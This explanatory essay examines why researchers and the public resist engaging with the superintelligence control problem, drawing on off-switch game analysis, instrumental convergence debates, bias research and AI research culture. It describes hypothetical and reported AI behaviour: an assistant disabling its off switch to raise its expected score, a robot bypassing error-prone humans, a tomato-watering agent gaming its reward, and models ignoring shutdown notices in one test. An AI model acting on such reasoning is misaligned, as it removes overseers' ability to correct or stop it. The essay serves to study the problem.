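# Why researchers, engineers and the public resist engaging with the control problem for superintelligence

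## The control problem and three ways of not engaging with it

The control problem is how to keep AI systems under human control once they are more capable than people. Writers on the subject usually have in mind superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Mathematicians and computer scientists have raised the problem since the early 1950s, and some consider it an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many of their colleagues and many members of the public have dismissed the problem, ranked it below other matters, or accepted it and carried on as before. Here, "reluctance" refers to all three responses, whatever the reason for them.

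### Why a capable system might resist correction

The worry starts with alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Developers often train a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want, and the system can satisfy the stand-in without doing what they want. Thorstad (2026), who doubts the larger argument, describes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. In a small system, such a failure does little harm because someone notices and fixes it. In a 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell considers systems far more capable than the people checking them. He argues that nobody can write down everything people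 care about, and that nobody can foresee or prevent the harm from a superhuman machine that pursues an incomplete objective on a global scale.

A machine can have a reason to disable its off switch, so the usual reply that someone can switch it off may fail. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Russell's short version of the argument, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Suppose a company sets an AI assistant to clear a backlog of invoices by Friday. The assistant scores 1 if it finishes and 0 if it does not. If uninterrupted, it finishes 95 times in 100, but there is a one-in-ten chance that a member of staff switches it off first. Leaving the switch alone gives an expected score of 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855, while disabling it gives 0.95. An assistant built to take the higher-scoring action will therefore disable the switch, even if it has no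 fear of death or wish to live.

The same reasoning applies if the invoices are replaced with almost any other task. This is the core of instrumental convergence, the argument that agents with very different goals would share subgoals such as avoiding shutdown and gaining resources. Steve Omohundro proposed a version in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known version in 2012. If the argument holds for a superintelligence, the off switch is a poor safeguard, because the machine will have anticipated it before its operators try to use it. Russell compares "just switch it off" to a plan for beating AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares.

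### When a machine would leave its switch alone

The invoice assistant treats its score as correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what changes if a robot is trying to help a person but is unsure what she wants. In their game, the robot can act immediately without asking her, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, she either allows the action or switches the robot off.

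In a made-up example, the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that paying a batch of invoices is worth +10 to the company, and a 40% chance that it is worth −10 because some invoices are fraudulent. Paying at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the person always judges correctly, she allows a good payment and stops a bad one, so waiting for her is worth 6 + 0 = 6. The robot does better by keeping its switch working because her decision carries information it lacks, not because it is obedient.

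But people make mistakes. If she decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, and the robot does better to bypass her once *e* passes 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure it is right, the threshold falls to 0.05. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot defers only while her error rate is below its own chance of being wrong. If it is certain, any human error is enough to make it bypass her, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible. A later extension, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), also finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, the machine must be uncertain about her preferences or it will disable the switch.

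So resistance to shutdown depends on design, which is good news up to a point. But a superintelligence might have good grounds for thinking its judgment better than its operators', and it could then override their attempts to switch it off, as an adult would override a toddler.

Critics attack an earlier step. Thorstad separates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will seek it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he finds none that does. In a companion paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad applies the same point to off switches. An agent may have many goals, and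 a catastrophe would wreck many of them. For example, if the invoice assistant loses 0.2 from its score for overriding staff, leaving the switch alone scores higher, at 0.855 against 0.75.

Someone worried about control will answer that the 0.2 is the whole difficulty. Developers have to build a penalty of the right size into the system and make sure it holds in situations they never tested. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for longer than most, thinks they will fail. Its *The Problem* (2024) gives the strongest form of the worry, which is that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

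Some formal work falls between these positions. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow assigned agents random desires and still found a bias towards choices that preserve those desires and leave less to chance. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may predict little unless we know the agent's goals. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which are the agents the control problem is about. Experiments have not settled the matter either. According to Thorstad, some leading models kept working after a shutdown notice in one much-discussed test, but clearer instructions removed most or all of the effect.

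### Warnings since 1951

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing said that people should feel greatly humbled as a species even if they could keep thinking machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". In another text that year, he wrote that such machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*).

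In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine may work faster than its operators can follow, so that they do not know when to turn it off until it is too late. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Unsold bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener advised checking, before starting such a machine, that "the purpose put into the machine" is what people actually want and not a "colorful imitation of it".

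Wiener also described the reluctance of his own day. He wrote that many people had "pooh-poohed the dangers of machine techniques" because they believed that nothing can come out of a machine that has not gone into it, and that humans can therefore always correct it. He answered that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the checkers programs of the time could beat their programmers.

The statistician I. J. Good is harder to place. His 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He expected it to design better machines, in an "intelligence explosion", and thought it would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In the next line, reprinted in flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964*, Good finds it curious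 that people so seldom make this point outside science fiction.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made the case at length in 2014. *The Economist* ended its review by saying that the implications deserved "hard thinking". Five years later, Russell complained that he had seen little such thinking and that much effort had gone instead into "various forms of denial", many of which he listed.

By 2023, some of the field's best-known figures had endorsed the warning. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement on 30 May of that year: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not the leaders of Meta. DW's *Top AI executives warn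 of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the preamble, which explains that the statement is so short because "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks.

That brevity makes the signatures weaker evidence. The sentence does not mention control or superintelligence, and a person could sign it while thinking only of terrorists with an AI-designed virus. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, launched a later, more specific statement on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

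The technology has since moved quickly. In July 2025, *Are AI existential risks real*, a commentary from the Brookings think tank, said there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. By December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, and agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Public models are not superintelligent, since they still fail at much of the work professionals are paid to do. But the control problem is no longer only about machines that nobody knows how to start building.

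### Disbelief, low priority, and inaction despite belief

Reluctance takes three forms that can look the same from the outside. One is disbelief, the view that the risk is unreal or negligible. Wiener's contemporaries are a clear example, because they were sure that a machine could never exceed what people had put into it.

People who treat the control problem as a low priority accept that the risk may be real but rank other matters above it. Brookings argues that the challenge "must eventually be faced", but that policymakers and researchers should give most of their time to more urgent harms. One reason for this position was that superintelligence seemed remote, which has since become less convincing. The other reason, that money and attention are scarce and some harms are already here, does not depend on a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

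Inaction despite belief means believing the risk is real without changing what one does. An example might be an engineer who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten but keeps making models more capable. He might also think he does more good inside the company than outside it, so the label describes his conduct without explaining his motives.

In *States of Denial*, the sociologist Stanley Cohen (2001) proposed a similar scheme for how people respond to atrocities and suffering. In literal denial, people claim that something did not happen or is not true. In interpretive denial, they admit that it happened but give it another meaning, as when officials call a forced expulsion a "transfer of populations". In implicatory denial, they accept both the facts and their usual meaning but reject what follows from them, saying that someone else will deal with it or that an ordinary person can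 do little.

Disbelief resembles what Cohen calls literal denial, and inaction despite belief resembles implicatory denial. Low priority fits less well, because Cohen sorts people by what they deny, which is not quite the same as sorting them by what they believe and do. People can give the problem low priority by reinterpreting the facts, as when they call a disobedient AI system an ordinary software bug, or by rejecting an implication, as when they accept the whole danger and still put child poverty first.

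The word "denial" is a bigger problem than the fit. Cohen writes that calling a person's "I didn't know" a denial assumes that she did know. He also allows that some denials are true and made in good faith, and that it can be sensible to reject the implication that one should act, since trying to stop a mugging might be quite stupid. His main cases are massacres and torture, which leave records and witnesses, whereas a catastrophe from superintelligence has not happened and may never happen. Saying that a sceptic is in denial about it, even one who finds Thorstad's objections convincing, assumes that the warning is correct, which is what she disputes.

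### Four explanations and what would test them

One possible explanation for the reluctance is human psychology. People may respond weakly to a danger that is abstract and has no precedent or known date. If so, the reluctance should appear even among people with no stake in AI and no training in it, and they should respond more strongly to a more vivid or immediate version of the same risk. Finding that the public already worried about the risk and acted on that worry would be evidence against this explanation.

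Another explanation is that AI researchers may have learned from their field's culture to see talk of superintelligence as unserious. If so, they should dismiss the problem more than equally informed outsiders do, and their views should shift when respected colleagues speak up, even without new evidence. This explanation would be hard to defend if researchers voiced the concern as freely as anyone else.

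Another explanation is self-interest, since money, careers and competition reward people for ignoring the problem. One test is whether people's estimates of the risk fall as their stake in AI rises, and whether those estimates go up after they leave the industry. The company heads who signed the 2023 statement already fit poorly with the simplest version, in which self-interest makes people doubt the risk, but they fit much better with a version in which it keeps people from acting.

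Finally, the reluctance may be reasonable, because the arguments have gaps, the evidence is thin and other problems deserve people's time more. This explanation is more plausible if the people who know the arguments best are often unpersuaded, and if sceptics change their minds when the facts change. If someone set the problem aside in 2025 because AI agents could not do AI research, and now sets it aside just as firmly for a new reason, that would be slight evidence against this explanation.

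## The view that human psychology is badly suited to this risk

People judge most dangers by what they remember, what they can picture and how the people around them react. None of this helps much with a catastrophe from superintelligence, which has no precedent and would leave nobody to learn from it if it caused extinction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, gave the fullest early version of this argument in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008). He described errors that psychologists can reliably produce in experiments and considered how each would affect someone thinking about the end of humanity. He used evidence on how people think about floods, insurance and drowning birds because he knew of no experiments on the psychology of existential risk.

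Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, drafted another list of biases in 2018 for a research agenda on AI and human survival, though a prospective co-author had it cut. Many bias experiments had failed to replicate by then, so Critch chose biases that had held up, and he aimed the list at the people building AI. People overrate their control over outcomes (a meta-analysis covers 53 experiments), grow fonder of things they see often (208 experiments), and think themselves less likely than their peers to get cancer or crash a car. Software teams also tend to put more effort into a failing approach. A team that has worked on a model for two years might therefore like it, trust it, resist abandoning it and expect any disaster to come from another company's model. This is a fairly small extrapolation from experiments that had nothing to do with AI.

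Campaigners have since added their own accounts. They have seen many people dismiss the warning, so they know these reactions well, but that experience also gives them a reason to blame the audience rather than the argument.

### Avoiding thoughts of death

Terror management theory grew out of the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* explains the theory's claim that people would feel crippling terror at knowing they will die if they did not protect themselves with self-esteem and with shared beliefs that promise some kind of permanence, such as a religion or a national culture. When death is on their minds, they also push the thought away directly, for example by turning off a report on death tolls or telling themselves they are not at risk.

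A warning about superintelligence looks like an especially bad reminder of death, because it covers the listener, her children and the culture she expected to outlast her. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, campaigners at the Seismic Foundation and other groups, argue that a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches attention but then sets off people's defences against thoughts of death, so that most dismiss it.

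Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, describe the standard experiment. Some participants write about their own death and others about something neutral, such as watching television. After a distracting task, everyone rates an essay that praises or criticises their country. In the classic results, people who wrote about death liked the patriotic essay more, as if defending a belief that protects them.

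Those results are now in serious doubt. *Many Labs 4* (2019), in which 21 laboratories tested 2,220 participants, tried to repeat a well-known terror management experiment from 1994 and failed under every condition, with or without help from the original authors. Treger and his co-authors also report a set of failed replications. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, pooled 64 results on a related prediction, that reminders of death make people follow whatever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was about a third of a standard deviation. After corrections for selective publication and flexible analysis, the estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15, which is compatible with no effect.

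The wider literature has the same problem. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), a review by Chen and colleagues of at least 643 studies, describes the replication evidence as conflicting. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a critique based on that review, finds clear signs that researchers selectively reported results supporting the theory.

One part of this explanation for reluctance has survived replication. In *Registered replication report study 3 from Trafimow and Hughes 2012*, Rife et al. (2025) worked with 22 laboratories and 3,447 participants and confirmed that an experimenter can bring death-related thoughts to people's minds. The explanation also depends on what people then do with those thoughts, which remains in doubt.

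People may still avoid the subject, even though the experiments failed. Those experiments measured how people rate essays after a delay, which is a different behaviour from changing the channel when a programme about extinction comes on. But the theory also has trouble explaining the response to nuclear weapons, which are just as deadly yet produced a mass movement. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that in 1983, when the film *The Day After* moved American opinion, people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. If that is right, people can face the prospect of mass death when it is familiar enough, and they resist engaging with the risk from superintelligence mainly because it is unfamiliar.

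### Growth that outruns intuition

Suppose a quantity doubles every six months, so that it goes from 1 to 4 in the first year. Someone who expects it to keep rising by 3 a year will forecast 16 after five years. By then it will have doubled ten times and reached 1,024, which is 64 times the forecast. The early evidence gives little warning of an error that size, since after 18 months the forecast is 5.5 and the true figure is only 8.

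Psychologists have studied this mistake, called exponential growth bias, since the 1970s. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) describes a March 2020 experiment with 227 Swiss students, mostly in fields like law, medicine and architecture. The students estimated how many infections a country with 974 would have after 30 days if infections grew by 26% a day. The correct answer is about a million, but the median guess was 15,000. Linear growth would give about 8,600, so the median guess was much closer to the linear figure than to the correct one. When the researchers described the same growth as a doubling every three days, the median guess rose to 256,000. More than 80% of the students believed that most other participants had guessed too low, so knowing about the bias did not protect them from it.

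The mistake also affects what people are willing to do. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, found that Americans underestimated the virus's growth over five days in March 2020 by 45.7%. A three-sentence warning about the error improved people's estimates and raised support for social distancing. In another experiment, all participants knew that cases were doubling every three days. Those who had to work out a 15-day forecast in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who estimated only the final number, and they also supported distancing more.

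*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies the idea to AI. It cites a trend in which capabilities double every seven months, and extrapolates from it to systems roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. If the public extrapolates linearly from the same data, it will expect much weaker systems and see less reason to hurry.

This argument has two problems. People usually hear about AI progress in doubling times, and presenting growth that way shrinks the bias. In a slower version of the Swiss problem, where infections doubled every eight days, the median guess was 15,000 and the correct answer was about 13,000. It is also unclear what "5,000 times more capable" means. The seven-month trend comes from METR, an organisation that measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, and completing tasks 5,000 times longer is not the same as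 being 5,000 times more intelligent.

The students in Zurich also knew that the growth was exponential, whereas people disagree about whether AI progress is. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and concluded that the fastest growth was already over. The best models kept improving through the rest of 2026 with no sign of levelling off, which counts against that conclusion. But they were arguing about which curve fits the data, and someone can be wrong about that without misunderstanding exponential growth.

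Even a perfect forecast of capabilities would show only how soon the control problem will arise. Someone who expects superintelligence in three years may also expect developers to control it.

### Nothing to remember and nothing to relate to

People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Yudkowsky describes a 1978 study in which participants thought accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. In a follow-up study, researchers counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors closely matched the coverage.

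His best example is flooding. People on flood plains refuse insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily, and they seem to worry only about losses up to those of the worst flood they remember. Dams can make this worse. Because dams prevent small floods, people take fewer precautions, and when a large flood comes it causes so much damage that the average yearly loss rises.

People have seen chatbots give false answers and small systems earn their rewards in silly ways, and developers usually fix such failures. If people treat AI as they treat rivers, they will judge the worst that could happen by the worst failure so far, and each successful repair will make them more confident. Extinction is the hardest risk to judge this way, because nobody can remember one.

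*The difficult psychology of existential risk*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, adds that people do remember the many predictions of the end of the world, all of them wrong. PauseAI treats this as an obstacle to belief, but it is also a fairly sensible reason for doubt, since people should ask for better evidence than usual when similar claims have a terrible record. Whether warnings about AI belong with the failed prophecies depends on the arguments behind them.

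Trippenbach and colleagues also point to the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better when we connect it to ourselves. A parent can imagine losing a child who had confided in a chatbot, but almost nobody can picture a superintelligence taking over the world except as a scene from a film. Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 warnings and rose in August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to AI.

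The search counts are suggestive, but they could reflect the amount of news coverage rather than personal relevance. The self-reference effect is also a finding about memory, so using it to explain which causes people take up requires a further assumption. In the group's own test of messages, the extinction message performed worst, which fits their account but does not show that this mechanism is the reason.

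The public does not seem to think extinction is much less likely than experts do, which is evidence against the idea that availability makes people underestimate it. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans and 143 people in China how likely extinction was within about a century. The median answer was 5% among the Americans and 15% among the Chinese participants. In an earlier survey of 80 experts on extinction risk, the median was 6%.

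These numbers are rough. In an earlier survey with different wording, only 3.1% of participants expected extinction within a hundred years, and the questions in the newer study covered extinction from any cause, from asteroids to AI. But the numbers are evidence against the simple explanation that people cannot take human extinction seriously because it has never happened.

### Insensitivity to scale

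Yudkowsky also describes a study in which researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. A popular explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil and put a price on that image. People also respond weakly to scale when human lives are at risk. In another study, when the stated risk of death from chlorinated water rose by a factor of 600, the amount people would pay to remove it rose by a factor of four.

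On this view, eight billion deaths do not feel much worse than eight million. PauseAI points out that a 1% chance of killing everyone should count for as much as the certain death of 80 million people, but it does not feel that way.

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a related thought experiment comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys the whole future, but he expected most people to disagree. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this with a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills 100%. Participants ranked these outcomes and no catastrophe from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which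 difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

The researchers randomly assigned people to different versions. One replaced humans with zebras, and another had the catastrophe sterilise people instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and a fourth described a very long and happy future for humanity if it survived. The researchers also ran parts of the experiment with students at Oxford and with people who named existential risk as their most important cause.

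| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | | |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

*Share of participants who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.*

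Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and forget about the future, and that this could partly explain why societies spend so little on preventing extinction. A short reminder had a large effect, which appeared in both countries. The effect of sterilisation is less certain, because the difference among Americans was not statistically significant.

It is less clear that the majority made a mistake. Going from no catastrophe to one that kills 80% of people adds four times as many deaths as going from 80% to 100%, so a participant who counts deaths will choose the first gap, which is almost the opposite of insensitivity to scale. That answer is wrong only if the loss of future generations matters more than the deaths of billions of living people, and moral philosophers disagree about that. Schubert (2019) is more cautious in *The Psychology of Existential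 Risk*, a summary for the Future of Life Institute, and says that lay views on the question may be "relatively unstable".

People can also want extinction prevented without finding it uniquely bad. In a preliminary study with 183 Americans, 78% called extinction bad, and the average answer on whether humanity needs to prevent it was 6 out of 7.

Coleman and colleagues also found that, when asked only about extinction, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But when another group ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. It ranked above only transport and car crashes. The median American said that extinction would need to be 30% likely this century to deserve first place, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

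If people set the bar that high because they had not grasped the scale, making the scale vivid should lower the bar. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first said how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This cut the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But when the same people divided resources between extinction and ordinary problems, they gave extinction no more weight than the control group did. In a separate test with 568 other people, the researchers tried 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which means multiplying how likely an outcome is by how good or bad it would be. The training did not change priorities either, and it lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

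The public seems more inclined to rank the risk low than to deny it, and people did not change that ranking when researchers corrected the reasoning thought to cause it. Coleman and colleagues suggest that such judgments may be fairly fixed. They also allow that people may care more about suffering happening now, or may doubt that anyone knows what would help.

### Spreading money too evenly

People who want to reduce existential risk may still divide their money badly. Humanity has to survive every danger, so the chances of surviving each one multiply. Suppose there are two independent dangers, one with a 20% chance of survival and the other with 60%, and a fixed budget could raise either chance by 30 percentage points. Splitting the budget evenly would make the overall chance of survival 35% × 75%, or about 26%. The money would do more good if it all went to the worse danger, making the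 overall chance 50% × 60%, or 30%.

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths worked out the general rule in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (2025). If *s* is the chance of surviving a danger without new spending and *a* is how much the full budget would add to that chance, the dangers with the lowest ratio *s*/*a* should get money first. They asked Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among three dangers to minimize the chance that any of the disasters would happen. Across two experiments, 2,072 people completed the task and passed a check on their understanding.

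Participants rightly gave more to dangers where money was more effective, but they spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the dangers that humanity was least likely to survive. In the second experiment, Elga and colleagues described the same choices as chances of survival instead of chances of disaster, and for some participants they also calculated how much the full budget would multiply each chance. Neither change brought people closer to the best answer, and the extra figure seems to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed the check, compared with about a third in the other groups.

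This is a real error with a known right answer, which is rare in this field. The experiment used abstract dangers with survival chances from 1% to 99%. If someone thinks humanity will very probably survive AI, pandemics and nuclear war alike, the multiplication makes little difference, and she can fund whatever reduces risk most per dollar. The error matters mainly for someone who already thinks the odds are bad. It might lead her to underfund work on the control problem, but it does not explain why other people ignore it.

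### Waiting for others to react first

In experiments from the 1960s, psychologists let smoke seep under the door of a room where people were waiting. Of the participants who were alone, 75% reported it. In groups of three ordinary participants, someone reported it 38% of the time. When a participant sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, the participant reported it only 10% of the time.

The two usual explanations are that each person may leave the job to someone else, and that each may look to the others to find out whether there is an emergency while trying to appear calm. Everyone then sees calm faces and concludes that nothing is wrong. Yudkowsky suggests that people who ask why more isn't being done about an existential risk may be doing this.

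Results from Coleman and colleagues give some support to the first explanation. Participants rated how much different groups could meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction on a seven-point scale, giving governments 5.8 and typical individual citizens 3.0. These ratings are consistent with people leaving the problem to someone else, but they are also probably correct.

The second fits AI less well than it fits a smoky room. Everyone in the room can see the smoke, but most people cannot judge for themselves whether a superintelligence would resist correction. If well-informed people seem relaxed, it is reasonable to treat that as some evidence about the danger. The 2023 statement on extinction should also have helped, since famous researchers and the heads of leading AI companies stopped looking calm in public. Trippenbach and colleagues found little strong evidence that it raised public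 interest in regulation. Perhaps the signal was too mixed, because the company heads who signed the statement went on building AI.

### When the same biases inflate fear

Most of these mechanisms can also make people overestimate a risk. Availability makes people overestimate dangers that they often see in newspapers and films, and machines turning on their makers have been a popular film subject for decades. Yudkowsky complained that journalists cited the *Terminator* films almost as if they were documentaries. He thought such stories distort the debate even among people who know they are fiction.

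People find a story more convincing when it has more detail, although added detail makes it less likely to be true. In one experiment, professional forecasters estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that a break in relations with the United States would follow. Their estimate was higher than the one a separate group gave for a break in relations for any reason. A step-by-step account of how an AI system takes over the world could seem more likely than it is for the same reason. Yudkowsky made a similar mistake when he put a 90% chance on AI being developed between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018. He later called the statement "complete gibberish".

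He argued that detailed reassurance has the same flaw. People also underestimate how small chances add up. If seven independent events each have a 90% chance of going right, the chance that all of them do is only 48%, but people tend to guess higher. They tend to guess too low when estimating the chance of at least one disaster out of seven, which is 52% if the disasters are independent and each has a 10% chance. Which error matters here depends on whether an AI catastrophe would require every link in a chain to hold, as sceptics think, or could happen by any of many separate routes, as worried people think. Evidence about human psychology can't settle that question. In the first case listeners will overrate the risk, and in the second they will underrate it.

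Feelings about a technology can also lead people to underestimate or overestimate its risks. When researchers gave people information that made nuclear power seem more beneficial, they also rated it as less risky, though the information didn't cover risk. Yudkowsky recalls that he expected the greatest benefits from AI and at first felt no anxiety about it. Someone who dislikes AI companies could make the opposite mistake and believe too easily that their products will kill everyone.

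Yudkowsky ended his list of biases with a warning against using it to dismiss people who disagree. He wrote that any true idea that makes people uncomfortable will resemble some known psychological error, so anyone who suspects a bias should first show that the other person has the facts wrong. By that standard, a sceptic who has read the case for instrumental convergence and rejects it for Thorstad's reasons should get a reply about the goals of artificial agents before anyone suggests that scope neglect explains her view.

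## The view that the culture of AI research discourages the question

David Krueger, an AI professor at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, found that most of his colleagues had not thought hard about where AI leads, even though they build it. He attributes this to the field's history and customs. If he is right, their resistance has less to do with general human psychology than with what young researchers learn from supervisors, reviewers and conference small talk about which questions a serious person asks.

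### How researchers stopped asking

Krueger writes in *Facing AI extinction*, an April 2023 column for *New Scientist*, that several waves of hype about AI had come to nothing by 2012. Most researchers had narrowed their aims to tasks such as autonomous driving and no longer asked what would happen if they managed to replicate human intelligence. When outsiders took up the question again, researchers were quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction. Krueger found that the researchers often didn't know the arguments themselves. Field (2025) also found, in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, that many AI experts were unfamiliar with specific safety concepts.

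Pursuing narrower goals was a sensible way for AI researchers to respond to failure. A team that promises a car that stays in its lane may well deliver one, and nobody on the team needs a view about superintelligence to do it. But according to Krueger, researchers kept the habit after the reason for it had gone. He recalls that when neural networks made their breakthrough in 2012, serious researchers still avoided the term "AI" and said they worked on machine learning.

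Krueger's memoir, *Diary of a Doomer* (2026), describes joining the University of Montreal as a master's student in 2013. He thought the experts might have good reasons not to worry, might be looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or might not have thought about it. He met a few who were looking forward to it, but most had not thought about the question. Over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen after superhuman AI arrived. When Krueger said he thought it would "eat the earth", everyone looked at him as if he were crazy and seemed surprised that he had a view at all.

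Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out the next year. Yoshua Bengio, a famous professor and one of Krueger's supervisors, said people were worried because they "read too much science fiction". He sent the lab's mailing list a radio interview in which he played down the danger, though he would later sign the 2023 statement on extinction. Krueger, then a master's student, replied that he agreed more with the alarmists. The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio, so the subject was hardly forbidden. But Krueger thinks researchers engaged only because the book's publicity made them feel they had to defend themselves.

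Krueger also noticed that researchers found fault with the credentials of each person who raised the alarm. In the second part of *Diary of a Doomer*, he recalls that they dismissed Bostrom as a philosopher. Russell had co-written the main AI textbook and spoken about the risk on a conference panel in 2013, but people in Krueger's circle wrote him off as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the approach that came before machine learning. That objection had some merit, because a textbook author from an earlier era might well misjudge neural networks. But because the objection changed with each person, researchers were probably reacting in part to the warning itself.

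Krueger has a stake in this debate. He initiated the 2023 statement, he was the person being mocked, and his memories come largely from one lab and the conferences he attended. His colleagues might tell the story of the drinks differently, since "it will eat the earth" was an odd thing to say about AI in 2013, even to people in other fields.

### Russell's list of dismissals

Russell's 2019 article covers much of the same period from a senior insider's position. He lists arguments he had read in articles or heard at conferences, and he thinks some of them hardly deserve a reply. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. But a calculator does not pursue anything. Another is that machines have never killed millions of people, so they never will. The same reasoning would have ruled out reactor accidents until the first one happened. According to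 the blogger Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, the book from which Russell took the article lists such arguments under "Instantly Regrettable Remarks" and says that well-known AI researchers made all of them.

The reply he heard most often was that people can always switch the machine off, but that fails if the machine has a reason to stop them. Russell gives much the same answer to Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who said that machines will not have an instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell's answer depends on the argument for instrumental convergence, which Thorstad and others dispute. LeCun may be wrong, but he did engage with a real question.

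Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees. Even if that were so, chimpanzees would still depend on people to let them survive.

Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because the right time to start depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the danger arrives. He also thinks the comparison is wrong, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas the field is putting huge resources into more capable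 AI. A closer comparison would be a project to move humanity to Mars with no plan for what anyone will breathe. Ng could answer that astronomers know what an asteroid is, while in 2019 nobody knew what a superintelligence would look like. A researcher could doubt the usefulness of early work for this reason without any tribal feeling.

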